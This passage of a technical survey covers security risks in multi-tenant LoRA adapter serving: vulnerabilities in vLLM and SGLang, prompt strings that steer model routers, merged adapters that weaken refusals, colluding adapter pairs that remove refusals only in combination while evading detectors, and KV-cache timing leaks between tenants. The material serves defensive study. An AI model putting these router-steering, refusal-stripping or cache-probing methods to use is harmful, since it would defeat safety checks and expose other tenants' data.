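The official description doesn't mention adapters. But according to a notice from CERT.UG, Uganda's computer emergency team, the flaw defeated the check on addresses beginning with `/v1`. Those addresses include the load and unload endpoints, so the flaw very likely exposed them on servers where runtime loading was on, although no official page confirms this.

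The flaw would not have affected many servers, because runtime loading is off by default. Corgea's *vLLM* page, a copy of the project's advisory, says that servers behind a standards-conforming web server such as nginx were also unaffected, so operators who had followed the advice to use a reverse proxy were probably safe. However, operators who copy old examples can still end up with an affected version, such as the vLLM 0.7.1 specified in AIBrix's sample configuration.

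### CVE-2026-15969: code execution through adapter loading

A more serious flaw, CVE-2026-15969, affects SGLang. It is in an endpoint that loads an adapter from data in the request. An attacker who can reach this endpoint can run commands on the server without credentials. On July 30, 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a notice about this and five other vulnerabilities in the engine.

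An attacker who can run commands inside the serving software does not need to steer the choice of adapter, because they can probably read every tenant's prompts and read or replace every tenant's adapters. The flaw that allows this involves pickle, a Python data format that can contain program instructions as well as numbers.

Another of the six flaws weakens the protection for ordinary adapter loading by exposing API keys on servers where the operator has set only an administrator key. SGLang's adapter manual includes an instruction to set that key for loading and unloading adapters, so operators who followed it and set no other key would have had the vulnerable configuration.

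CERT/CC had no patch to recommend when it published the notice, and said its attempts to coordinate with the project had failed. It suggested four measures in the meantime:

- keep SGLang's interfaces off untrusted networks
- use network segmentation and access controls to block the vulnerable endpoints
- change the setting `SGLANG_USE_PICKLE_IPC` to false
- disable endpoints that nobody uses.

It is unclear whether a patch has followed. The maintainers had begun to replace pickle with a safer format by the time of the notice. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-15969* (2026) reproduces a US National Vulnerability Database entry that lists versions up to 0.5.15 as affected. This may mean that the next version fixed the flaw, or only that 0.5.15 was the newest version when the entry was written. HOL (2026), a site that tracks these records, checked the official one on November 5 and reported that it had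 last changed on August 4. Action1, which sells patching software, reports in *CVE-2026-15974* that an update resolves the group of flaws. CERT/CC's notice doesn't support this, but CERT/CC last updated it on the day of publication.

Upgrading past version 0.5.15 isn't enough to make a server safe. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), published in October, describes a code-execution flaw in versions 0.5.10 to 0.5.22. The flaw doesn't involve adapter loading. It is in an optional debugging component where CERT/CC had already reported a similar flaw in July. Until the project confirms a fix for the adapter endpoint, operators should assume the endpoint is still vulnerable and block it.

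A November attack on NEAR AI, which sells private AI inference, gives an idea of the consequences. NEAR AI (2026) reported that an intruder used an SGLang flaw to run code on one of its servers. On November 8, the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including requests in a confidential mode meant to hide data even from the company. The intruder also took account details for about 100 users and data from 18 AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026), the company hasn't given the flaw's CVE number, so there is no evidence that the attack involved adapters.

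### Can the wording of a prompt steer a router?

A user who can't name or load an adapter may still be able to influence a router through the prompt. The most detailed evidence comes from Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, who studied routers that save money by choosing between two whole models. Such a router sends hard questions to an expensive, strong model and easy ones to a cheap, weak model. It calculates a score S(x) for each query x and compares it with a threshold τ:

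use the strong model if S(x) ≥ τ

The operator sets τ so that only a certain share of queries goes to the strong model, here about half.

A user might manipulate the router to get the strong model at a discount, which is possible when the application charges less per query than that model costs. A malicious user might also want to run up the application's bill. For example, if a strong answer costs 10 cents and a weak one costs 1 cent, a router that splits queries evenly costs 5.5 cents per query on average, and one that sends everything to the strong model costs 10 cents.

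Shafran and colleagues tested four open-source routers. For each router they prepared ten short strings of text and put each string in front of many different queries. The strings didn't depend on the query. The table shows the share of queries that moved to the strong model, out of those that the router would otherwise have sent to the weak one:

| How the router scores a query | Open-ended questions | Multiple choice | School mathematics |
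|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to earlier queries | 100% | 90% | 98% |
| Matrix factorisation | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Small text classifier (BERT) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 73% | 95% | 94% |

No queries moved from the strong model to the weak one. Even in the least successful case, the strong model's share of all queries rose from 57% to 88%. The strings exploited quirks in how the routers compute their scores. Telling the router in plain English to treat a query as complex didn't work well.

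The added text did little harm to the answers. On the mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 44–50%, depending on the router, to 63–67%, because the strong model was much better at them. Scores on the other two sets barely changed, since the two models performed about equally well on them. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B as the strong model and a compressed version of Mixtral as the weak one. Both are old, but the attack targets the router, and it had similar success in a smaller set of tests with GPT-4 as the strong model.

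These figures are for attackers who know exactly how the router works. Shafran and colleagues also found that strings prepared on one router worked on others, including commercial ones. An attacker could therefore prepare strings on their own router without querying the target first.

One possible defence is to reject text that looks unnatural, commonly measured by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. The original strings had unusually high perplexity, so a filter could catch them, but Shafran and colleagues then produced low-perplexity strings that still worked. They also suggest looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often, which doesn't depend on recognising the text.

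Routing can also shift without an attacker. When Shafran and colleagues set the threshold using general chat queries and then applied it to multiple-choice and mathematics questions, the routers sent about 98% of those questions to the strong model. An odd routing pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that somebody is manipulating the router.

### How much of this applies to adapter routers?

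Adapter routers have the same weakness, because they compute a score from the user's text. Trained gates and BERT classifiers learn their scores from examples, and ordinary training does not prepare them for deliberately misleading text. Kim and colleagues' experiments on mixture-of-experts models give some further support, since they showed that the kind of request can change how much weight a gate gives each expert. Routers that need no training, such as Arrow and SpectR, also depend on the user's text, which the base model processes first.

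The similarity is greatest for routers that choose once per request. JevSoup reads the whole request and assigns a probability to each adapter. LoRAWeaver averages the hidden states of all the tokens before it scores the adapters, so added text can shift the average. If a user adds 60 tokens to a 20-token question, the added tokens carry three quarters of the weight in that average. This follows from the published method but hasn't been tested as an attack.

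Arrow, SpectR and LAG select adapters separately for each token at every layer. Text added to the prompt affects the selections for later tokens only indirectly, by changing their hidden states. To steer a whole answer, an attacker would have to shift thousands of selections in the same direction. That seems harder than steering a router that selects once per request, although shifting only some of the selections might be enough.

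Shafran and colleagues' attackers only had to push one score over a fixed threshold. With hundreds of adapters, an attacker has to raise one adapter's score above all the others, and text that raises it may also raise the scores of similar adapters. But an adapter router is supposed to respond to a prompt's subject, so a user who wants the adapter for database queries can probably get it just by asking about databases. This is only a problem if the user isn't supposed to have access to that adapter.

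What an attacker can see depends on whether the weights are public. Arrow's scores depend only on the base model, the adapters' weights and the input, so if all the weights are public, anyone can rebuild the router and test prompts on it privately. That is a stronger position than attackers had in the black-box tests, where they had to practise on a different router. If the adapters are private, an attacker may not even know which adapters the router chooses from. The model's answer may reveal little about which adapters ran, because many adapters produce similar text.

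The provider may also find it harder to notice steering towards a particular adapter than towards an expensive model, which raises the bill and shifts the model's share of requests away from a set target. An adapter library usually has no such target, so a user whose requests nearly always go to one adapter might be manipulating the router or might just work in one field.

**Users might steer routing** to get the knowledge or abilities in another tenant's adapter, or to avoid an adapter that makes the model more cautious. They probably wouldn't do it to save money, because adapters on the same base model cost nearly the same to run. Shafran and colleagues raise a similar possibility for systems that detect harmful content with several models, each tuned to a different kind of harm. Steering a text away from the model tuned to its kind of harm could help it escape detection, but they leave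 this for future work.

Someone other than the user might also be able to steer the router. An attacker needs to control only part of the prompt, and in the multiple-choice and mathematics tests, fixed instructions came before the added string. In principle, text in a web page or document that an assistant reads could influence which adapter handles another person's request.

Access rules would help more with adapters than with whole models. Developers who route between two models usually want every user to be able to reach both. But a provider with many tenants can remove the adapters a user isn't allowed to use before the router scores any, so no prompt can select them. The user could still steer among the permitted adapters, or away from a cautious one.

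It is unclear whether anyone has tested this directly. The papers on adapter routers discussed earlier use ordinary inputs, and *Rerouting LLM Routers* tests routing between whole models. Prompts can probably steer adapter routers to some degree, and more easily when the router makes one choice per request. But the success rates of 73% to 100% come from a simpler problem, with two candidates and one threshold, so they are a poor guide to how often an attacker could select a particular adapter from a large library.

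## Do adapters that are safe alone stay safe together?

Adapters that are safe alone do not always stay safe together. Combining adapters trained without malicious intent usually makes the model somewhat less capable, and it can also make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Most experiments with such adapters measure only capability, so there is less evidence about safety than the number of papers suggests. Researchers have also built pairs of adapters that behave well separately but misbehave almost every time they are loaded together.

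### Why two safe adapters can add up to an unsafe model

When a server composes two adapters, each layer adds both corrections to the base model's output, scaled by the adapters' strengths. The first adapter's author trained it without the second correction, but it still works as intended on inputs where that correction is close to zero. On other inputs, the two corrections can partly cancel if they point in opposite directions, or add up to a larger correction than either author tested if they point in the same direction. Researchers call these effects interference.

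Interference can weaken refusals even if both adapters pass a safety test. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses a request whenever some internal score is above 1. The figures below are invented:

| Adapters applied | Score for a harmful request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | Refuses |
| First only | 1.8 | Refuses |
| Second only | 1.8 | Refuses |
| Both | 0.6 | Complies |

Each adapter lowers the score by 1.2 as a side effect of its training, and the score falls below the threshold only when both are active. Real models are harder to predict because refusal doesn't depend on a single number, and the adapters' effects on the answer don't add up even though their weights do. The layers aren't linear, and one adapter's change to an early layer alters the inputs that the other receives in later layers.

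A server can reduce interference by lowering the adapters' strengths, but this dilutes each adapter's effect. If it gives four adapters a strength of 0.25 each, an adapter that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests supplies only a quarter of its usual correction.

### Refusals after a four-adapter merge

In *LoRI*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) measured refusals directly. They trained four rank-32 adapters for Llama-3-8B, one each for language understanding, school mathematics, programming and safety, then merged all four. They trained the safety adapter on ordinary instructions and 2,000 safety examples.

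The scores in the table are percentages. In the code column, a problem counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. The last column is the share of harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set that the model refused.

| Adapters | Language | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval) | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, each used alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| Merged by weighted sum | 85.0 | 57.8 | 22.3 | 84.4 |
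| Merged by combining the A and B matrices separately | 84.8 | 54.1 | 23.3 | 79.4 |
| Merged after removing small weights | 81.9 | 50.3 | 42.4 | 74.4 |
| Merged with TIES | 72.6 | 24.0 | 51.7 | 77.8 |
| Merged with DARE | 79.1 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 74.1 |
| LoRI, each used alone | 87.3 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI, merged by weighted sum | 83.2 | 55.8 | 62.2 | 86.6 |

TIES removes small weights and resolves conflicts over whether a weight should go up or down. DARE removes weights at random and scales up the rest.

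With the ordinary safety adapter alone, the model failed to refuse 8.4% of the harmful requests. After merging, it failed to refuse 15.6% to 25.9% of them, depending on the method.

Combining the A and B matrices separately led to fewer refusals than the weighted sum. This method creates the same cross terms as Arrow, so a router that mixes adapters the way Arrow does may add a safety risk, though this is only one comparison.

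A provider that chose a method by its average score could pick the wrong one. In the table, DARE has the highest average of the five methods for ordinary adapters, 63.9 across the four columns, but also the lowest refusal rate. *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (2026) warns that merging can dilute safety adapters and recommends reporting the worst result as well as the average. That wouldn't have been enough here, because removing small weights has the best worst case, keeping at least 78% of every separate adapter's score, yet leaves refusals at 74.4%. The same paper also recommends treating safety as a protected category, which a provider could do by setting a minimum refusal rate before comparing anything else.

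It is unclear how much of the loss in refusals came from interference rather than dilution, because the merging weights can also reduce each adapter's strength (to 0.3 in one version of LoRI). The base model was apparently a Llama model without chat training, so the safety adapter probably produced most of the refusals. The experiment is therefore better evidence about weakening a safety adapter than about damaging a model that already refuses without one.

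### Training adapters to interfere less

LoRI is also the name of the training method in the last two rows of the table. Each adapter gets its own A matrix, which is filled with random numbers and frozen, and training changes only B. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/64. Two LoRI adapters therefore respond to almost entirely different directions in the input, and their corrections, compared as whole matrices, are also nearly perpendicular.

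This worked well for code, where the merged model lost only one point, but refusals still fell by 6.2 points. One possible reason is that the same input can activate two perpendicular adapters. Most inputs have some component along each adapter's directions, so a chemistry request can also activate the mathematics adapter.

*Palette* (2026) tries to prevent this by training each adapter to leave the model's internal activations almost unchanged outside its own subject. Its adapters relax refusals in particular subjects for authorised users, and the provider can add several together without training a new one for every combination. The combined model is meant to answer more requests only in the chosen subjects.

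A provider can't combine LoRI with SEQR routing, because LoRI requires the adapters' A matrices to be independent, while SEQR requires all adapters to share one A matrix.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that merging in a safety adapter isn't reliable enough where strong guarantees matter. They suggest training each adapter on safety data first and then on its task. Ordinary LoRA adapters lost much of their safety training during task training, especially on the language task, which had about 170,000 examples. A version of LoRI that trains only 10% of the numbers in B preserved it best.

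All these methods depend on the cooperation of the adapter's author. They suit a provider that trains its own adapters or sets rules for its customers, but they offer little protection against an author who wants a combination to fail.

### Merges that measured only capability

Other merging experiments show how much a sum of adapters can undo what the base model or the separate adapters had learned, though they didn't measure refusals.

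In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) added four public adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions. The adapters covered mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. At full strength, they reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 0.707 to 0.603 and on HumanEval from 0.628 to 0.445, or from 103 to 73 of the 164 programming problems. Accuracy on a harder set of mathematics problems barely changed, from 0.154 to 0.142.

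Halving every adapter's strength brought GSM8K back to 0.705 and HumanEval to 0.561. But all four were capability adapters, and halving a safety adapter's strength would also halve the correction that produces refusals.

Some of the damage may not have come from combining adapters. The mathematics adapter's correction was about ten times as large as any of the others, and none of the four improved the GSM8K score when used alone. If the corrections were perpendicular, the mathematics adapter would account for almost 98% of the squared size of the sum. When Aharon and colleagues searched for the best strength for each adapter on a small set of trial questions, they got −0.5 for the mathematics adapter, so the model did better on those questions with half of that adapter subtracted.

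One adapter was listed for Llama-3.1, but its author had trained it on the older Llama-3. In a controlled comparison, including this mislabelled adapter increased the loss on GSM8K from 9.2 to 21.7 points. A provider that sees a combination fail should therefore first check that every adapter matches the base model.

Chen and Tan (2026), in *HiP-LoRA*, found larger losses with honest adapters. They trained four adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and merged them by simple addition:

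| Test | LoRA alone | LoRA merged | HiP-LoRA alone | HiP-LoRA merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 37.3 | 31.4 | 39.4 | 37.0 |
| Science questions (ScienceQA) | 92.3 | 32.2 | 94.1 | 79.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 55.6 | 25.1 | 57.4 | 49.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval, one attempt) | 29.5 | 17.0 | 31.5 | 27.8 |

Over six scores, including two more for programming, the average loss was 20.24 points for ordinary LoRA adapters and 5.42 for HiP-LoRA. Chen and Tan also counted a merge as a failure if a score fell below 90% of the separate adapter's score. When they merged the same adapters with TIES, 38% of the sampled merges failed for ordinary LoRA and 4.5% for HiP-LoRA.

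Their explanation is that some directions in the base model's weights matter to many tasks. Singular value decomposition, which Arrow applies to adapters, can also rank the directions of a base matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. Ordinary adapters often change the strongest directions, and four adapters may change them in conflicting ways. HiP-LoRA lets one part of each adapter change the 32 strongest directions, with a penalty on those changes, and restricts the other part to the remaining directions.

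The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the method. Removing one direction at a time did more damage when the direction was stronger, with a correlation of 0.86, but this comes from only 29 tests, and the plausible range for the correlation is 0.14 to 0.95. The relationship was much weaker when a direction was reversed or had noise added to it.

These two experiments and the LoRI merge all used Llama models with about 8 billion weights, but the simplest merges of ordinary adapters lowered GSM8K scores by very different amounts. The loss was about 7 points for the weighted sum in the LoRI experiment, 10 for the full-strength merge by Aharon and colleagues, and 31 for the one by Chen and Tan. Differences in the adapters' strengths probably explain part of this, since the smallest loss came from a weighted sum and the largest from plain addition. Still, one successful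 merge is poor evidence that the next will succeed.

A capability score is also a poor substitute for a safety test. The losses were so uneven across subjects that a provider can't use a mathematics score to estimate refusals. A merge that damages skills could still plausibly damage refusals, and vice versa, because instruction-tuned models learn both after their initial training.

### Suppressed behaviour that returns

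Zou (2026), in *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces*, found that merging can bring back behaviour that an adapter had suppressed. Zou merged two adapters for Qwen3-14B, one trained on medical text and the other trained to follow instructions, with strengths that added up to 1. As the medical adapter's share increased, the model started writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt forbade it and the instruction adapter normally suppressed it. Zou traced the conflict between the two adapters mainly to the last 6 to 10 layers.

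This resembles a safety failure, because refusal training also suppresses things a model could otherwise do. But the experiment measured whether the model obeyed instructions about format and medical questions, and it didn't test harmful requests. Raising one adapter's strength also lowered the other's, so dilution could explain at least part of the result.

The paper's most striking figure is a 3- to 15-fold increase in written-out reasoning across eight model families. That figure compares the instruction and medical adapters, each used alone, so it doesn't measure the effect of blending them. Zou also acknowledges that the medical training data may have contained written-out reasoning, which the adapter could have copied.

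### Many ordinary merges stay safe

*A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) found no such weakening in ordinary merges. The researchers merged every pair of five models fine-tuned for different tasks, then gave the ten merged models harmful requests from the AdvBench collection. The models complied with almost none of them. The requests were plain, with no attempt to get around refusals, so the result doesn't show how the merged models handle subtler ones.

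*When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) points out that common merging methods are designed to preserve task skills, not safety. But it cites work in which merging made models safer.

These findings may differ from LoRI's because the refusals came from different sources. In the ten pairwise merges, both models inherited their refusals from the same safety-trained base, whereas in the LoRI merge, one of the four adapters apparently supplied most of them. If this explanation is right, a provider is safer with a base model that already refuses harmful requests than with a separate safety adapter that weakens whenever it is combined with others. Nobody seems to have compared the two arrangements directly.

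### Colluding LoRA: harmful only as a pair

Adapters that are harmful only in combination are a much more serious problem than ordinary interference. In *Colluding LoRA*, Ding (2026) built pairs of adapters that kept the model's refusals intact when loaded singly but removed most of them when combined. The harmful requests needed no special wording, whereas the usual backdoor in a single adapter is triggered by a particular phrase or other signal in the prompt.

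Ding tested three small open models: Llama3-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma2-2B-It. One adapter made the model write in a Shakespearean style, and the other improved its mathematics. Each adapter changed only the attention matrices and had less than 0.5% as many weights as the model.

On AdvBench, the adapters loaded separately often had an attack success rate of 0.0%, about the same as the base models. With both loaded, Llama3-8B's rate was 98.2%. Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 100% when measured with Llama Guard 3, a general safety classifier, and 91.1% when measured with the classifier from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

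Success rates were lower on HarmBench's own requests, which are harder, but most of the harm still appeared only when both adapters were present. Ding thinks the rates were lower because the adapters had been developed with other AdvBench requests. The figures near 100% therefore probably overstate how well the effect carries over to new kinds of request.

The combined model remained useful for ordinary work. It refused no more than 3% of harmless requests, and its general knowledge scores stayed close to the base model's. Both adapters also served their apparent purposes. A provider that checked each adapter's safety and then checked the combination only for usefulness would have found nothing wrong.

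Ding also combined each adapter with an unrelated, harmless coding adapter to test whether any combination would have the same effect. Neither combination removed the refusals. The coding and style adapters together were about as safe as the coding adapter alone, and the coding and mathematics adapters together were also safe. General damage from merging is therefore an unlikely explanation. But Ding tested only one unrelated adapter, so other combinations in a large library could still fail by accident.

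Harmful behaviour also appeared when Ding split it across three or four adapters for Llama3-8B. Testing every pair might therefore miss a set that is harmful only when all its adapters are combined, although this is less likely to happen in practice with larger sets.

Two existing tools for inspecting adapters were of little help. PEFTGuard, a detector trained on known backdoors, classified both adapters as harmless. SafeLoRA compares an adapter's weights with a direction associated with safety training. Its scores for the pair mostly fell between those for a harmless adapter and a harmful one, with no clear separation.

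Either adapter alone made the model somewhat more likely to give a harmful answer, even though it remained about as likely to refuse as the base model. This resembles the invented example above, in which each adapter brings the model closer to the threshold without crossing it. A provider that records only whether the model refused would miss this shift. Ordinary adapters might cause similar shifts, though, so a shift alone wouldn't prove that an adapter was malicious.

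### LoRango: the same problem in image models

*LoRango* (2026) found a similar effect in models that generate images. Each adapter did something useful by itself, such as applying a style. Loaded with its matching partner, it changed the image in a way the user hadn't requested. The main test used 3,000 images for each condition:

| Model | Either adapter alone | Matched pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.8–4.6% | 97.9% |
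| Stable Diffusion XL | 2.8–3.4% | 98.7% |

These figures are the shares of images in which an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the unwanted change. In a separate test, mismatched pairs produced it only 0.50% of the time. Matched pairs loaded alongside four unrelated adapters still produced it 87% to 99% of the time.

*LoRango* shows that a pair of adapters can make unwanted changes to the subject's identity, the overall style, the material of an object or the structure of the scene. It doesn't show that a pair can defeat a safety filter, because none of the changes involved bypassing refusals or producing illegal images. Some changes could still be harmful in a commercial service, for instance if a retailer's picture showed the wrong product.

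The effect also appeared on two newer kinds of image model, SD3 and FLUX, though those tests used only 20 images per condition. Without retraining, the pairs for Stable Diffusion XL worked at rates of 95% to 100% on RealVisXL, a model derived from it.

Some image services may be especially exposed because their users routinely combine adapters, as the Alibaba data showed. A malicious pair could become one of the recurring combinations if many users found the two adapters useful together.

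### How would a harmful pair reach the same request?

Two adapters can combine their effects only if both run on the same request. Sharing a server or a batch isn't enough, because the server computes each request's correction separately.

An outside author would have to persuade someone to load both adapters, perhaps by recommending them as a set. A tenant could combine them much more easily if the provider tests uploads one at a time but lets tenants use them together. To remove the model's refusals, the tenant could upload two adapters that each pass the test and then request both. This follows from Ding's results, but no one has reported it happening on a commercial service.

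A router could also select both adapters without anyone requesting the pair, if both ranked among the top few for the same request. In a large library, a style adapter and a mathematics adapter would rarely be the two best matches for a harmful question. But authors and users may be able to influence the router's scores, as the previous sections described, and nobody has tested whether they could do so for a colluding pair.

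The adapters' strengths matter too. Ding's main experiment added both adapters at full strength, but routers like Arrow use weights that add up to 1, so two equally good matches would each run at half strength. Ding found signs that the effect survives small changes in strength, which doesn't establish whether it survives at half strength. *LoRango* also loaded its adapters at fixed strengths. A router that changes the mix for every token and layer would be a harder test of the effect, because both adapters might run together in only some parts of the network.

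The language models in these tests had 2 to 8 billion weights, far fewer than the strongest current models, and it is unknown whether the effect occurs in much larger ones. This limitation matters less for multi-tenant serving, because public adapters are often made for models of about this size. The larger weakness is that the evidence consists of only two demonstrations, one for language and one for images, and both used adapters that the researchers built for the purpose. They prove that testing adapters separately can miss a harmful combination, but they don't show how common such combinations are.

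### One adapter for the whole request

A server avoids this failure if it applies only one adapter to each request. With two adapters in the library, each request runs either W0 + B1A1 or W0 + B2A2, and the provider can test both in advance. The combined model, W0 + B1A1 + B2A2, runs only if the server blends the adapters, and the provider can't establish that it is safe by testing the other two.

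Separate tests cover a request only if the same adapter runs throughout it. Some routers use one adapter at a time but choose again for every token and layer. One adapter might then run in the tenth layer and another in the eleventh, a combination that neither separate test covered. Switching between tokens also mixes the adapters' effects, because later tokens use results that the server stored while a different adapter was running. Ding's experiments didn't cover either kind of switching, so the risk is unknown.

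With an always-on safety adapter, every request also combines adapters, even if the router selects only one task adapter. The provider would need to test each task adapter together with the safety adapter, at the strengths it will use. Building the safety training into the base model avoids that extra combination.

If each request uses only one adapter, a user who needs two skills may get a worse answer, and LoRAWeaver's mix of adapters beat the specialist adapter on one set of science questions. An adapter that is harmful by itself also runs at full strength when used alone, whereas a blend can sometimes dilute its effect, as happened with one of the harmful experts in the mixture-of-experts experiments. Choosing one adapter per request therefore protects against harmful combinations but makes the safety test of each separate adapter more important.

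## What can one tenant learn about another, or do to it?

Tenants on a shared server can affect one another even if each request uses a single, well-tested adapter, because their requests share caches, GPU memory and a queue. A badly designed cache can give one tenant results computed with another's adapter, and response times can reveal text that other tenants have sent. A tenant can also slow down the others by using many adapters at once or a few very large ones.

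### Why cached results depend on the adapter

The KV cache holds a key and a value, two lists of numbers, for every token at each layer. If X represents the tokens at one layer and W is the base matrix that produces the keys, the base model computes K = XW. An adapter that adds a correction Δ to this matrix gives

K = X(W + Δ)

The same text has different keys and values under different adapters when those adapters modify the key and value projection matrices. An adapter that leaves both matrices unchanged still affects the cache, because it changes the inputs that later layers receive.

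Cached entries can also become stale when an adapter's weights change. *CacheReforge* (2026) describes a server that keeps the cache for a long prompt while a training program updates the adapter, so the old entries come from weights the server no longer uses. The same could happen on a server that identifies adapters only by name, if the weights behind a name are replaced. Such a server needs to clear the old entries or give each version its own identifier.

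### What goes into vLLM's cache key

vLLM divides text into blocks of 16 tokens by default and stores the results for each full block under a cache key (which has nothing to do with the keys inside the model). According to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, this cache key is a hash, a short fingerprint of several inputs:

cache key = hash(previous block's cache key, tokens in this block, extra values)

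The extra values include the adapter's ID and a fingerprint of any image in the prompt. The first block can also include a salt, a string that the request supplies to keep its cache separate from others.

Each cache key depends on the previous one, so a difference in one block changes that block's key and all later keys. With 16-token blocks, a 40-token prompt has two full blocks and eight leftover tokens that the server doesn't cache. A prompt that differs from it only at token 20 can share the first block but not the second. Prompts with different salts in the first block therefore can't share any cached blocks.

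The adapter ID is there to keep results correct, but it also gives tenants some privacy. If only one tenant can use an adapter, no other tenant's request can match the cache entries made with it. Tenants who share the base model or a catalogue adapter don't have this protection, so they need different salts.

The salt is an optional field in the request. A provider that relies on it should set the field in its own front end, based on the caller's account, and discard any value the client sent. Otherwise a tenant could forget the salt or try to use another tenant's.

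### When a shared cache ignores the adapter

Large deployments often add a second cache outside the engine, so that one server can reuse another's results. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao et al., 2026) audited three connectors that link vLLM to such a cache. All three built their cache keys from the text and a few details about the model. None received the adapter ID or the salt, although the engine had both.

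A server running one adapter can then load cached results that another server computed with a different adapter. It reports no error and continues the answer using its own adapter's weights and the other adapter's cache. In the experiments, this lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.64 with ordinary requests and no attacker.

An observer on one server could tell from response times, with 93% accuracy, which of several candidate prompts a user on another server had sent. The user had supplied a salt to prevent this, but the information leaked because the salt worked inside the engine and had no effect on the shared cache.

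Adding the adapter ID to the shared cache key is an unreliable fix because each server numbers its adapters separately. Two servers may give the same adapter different numbers, which would prevent legitimate sharing. They could presumably also give two different adapters the same number, which would bring the original problem back. The fix is also complicated by vLLM's design, since the part that looks up cached results has access to the adapter's identity, but the part that stores them may not.

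Song and colleagues solved both problems by attaching a stable description of the adapter, salt and model version to each request and server. This eliminated the unsafe reuse in their tests and changed the time for a cache hit by at most 0.34 milliseconds. The cache needs more storage because it keeps separate copies for each adapter and salt.

The vLLM experiments used an old version, 0.9.2, but the SGLang experiments included the much newer 0.5.20. An operator can check its system by sending the same long prompt to two servers under different adapters and seeing whether the second server loads stored results. If it does, the operator can give each adapter and tenant a separate area of the shared cache until a fix is available.

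### Activated LoRA: sharing a cache on purpose

With separate caches, each adapter has to process the whole conversation again. This takes a lot of extra compute when several adapters work on the same long text, as when one answers a question and another checks the answer. Kliukovkin found nine serving systems that address cache reuse across adapters. All but one of their techniques either give approximate results or require specially trained adapters.

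Activated LoRA gives exact results but needs specially trained adapters. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues (2025), in *Activated LoRA*, designed these adapters to switch on partway through the text, usually at a short activation phrase. If the phrase begins at token t, the server computes:

- K = XW for the tokens before t
- K = X(W + Δ) for token t and everything after it.

The cache stays correct because, in these language models, the results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Everything before the activation phrase therefore goes through the same calculation as in the base model, and Greenewald and colleagues prove that all the internal results are identical. The results from the phrase onwards are specific to one adapter, so no other adapter can reuse them.

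In *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA*, Li, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) added this method to vLLM by leaving the adapter ID out of the cache keys for text before the activation phrase. Adapters then produced 16 tokens up to 58 times as fast as with ordinary LoRA.

The same change removes the privacy that separate adapter IDs provided. This table, deduced from the cache keys, shows when two requests that start with the same text can share a cache:

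| First request | Second request | Can they share? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter A | Ordinary adapter B | No |
| Ordinary adapter A | Base model | No |
| Activated adapter A | Activated adapter B | Yes, before activation |
| Activated adapter A | Base model | Yes, before activation |
| Any of these | Any of these, with a different salt | No |

A tenant with access only to the base model could therefore test whether someone has sent a particular text to another tenant's activated adapter. This is an inference, not a reported attack. Giving each tenant its own salt should prevent such tests while keeping most of the benefit, because the adapters that share a long conversation usually belong to the same tenant.

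### How much do response times reveal?

When the server finds a prompt's opening in its cache, it skips computing that part and the answer starts sooner. *Governing the KV Cache* (Addagada, 2026) measured the difference on an A100 GPU with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. With a shared opening of 2,119 tokens, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds without the cache and 32.8 with it. With a 1,447-token opening, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

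*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) found that the timing gap between cache hits and misses was larger for longer shared text and bigger models, and smaller on faster GPUs. It almost disappeared on a busy server, where queueing took up most of the response time. On a quiet server, though, even a small gap can be enough to detect a hit. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) reports a test in which the cached text differed in length by a single token. A classifier recognised 88% of the hits and mistook 10% of the misses for hits.

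An attacker who sees a cache hit learns that someone has recently sent the same text, but must already have a guess to test. With 16-token blocks, reconstructing unknown free text is practically impossible, because the attacker would have to guess all 16 tokens at once. Confirming a guess is much easier. Addagada gives the example of a banking application that always uses the same wording and changes only the account number and month. An attacker who knows the wording could check with one request whether somebody has asked about a particular account.

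On an adapter server, the matching text must also have been processed with the same adapter, or with activated adapters that share a cache. Exposure is therefore probably greatest for popular catalogue adapters and for applications where many end users share one tenant's adapter. A per-tenant salt doesn't separate those end users from one another.

### Can a provider hide cache hits?

Separate salts stop cache hits between tenants, but the server must then process shared text again for each tenant. The amount of extra processing depends on the workload. Pennas and colleagues cite earlier research in which 9% to 60% of requests from the same user shared an opening, compared with up to 30% across users. Salts keep the savings from reuse within one user's requests but lose those from reuse across users. Several research systems try to keep both.

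Pennas and colleagues' CacheSolidarity system records which user created each cache entry. It lets a second user benefit from the entry once, then marks it and restricts further sharing. This allowed up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than separate caches for each user.

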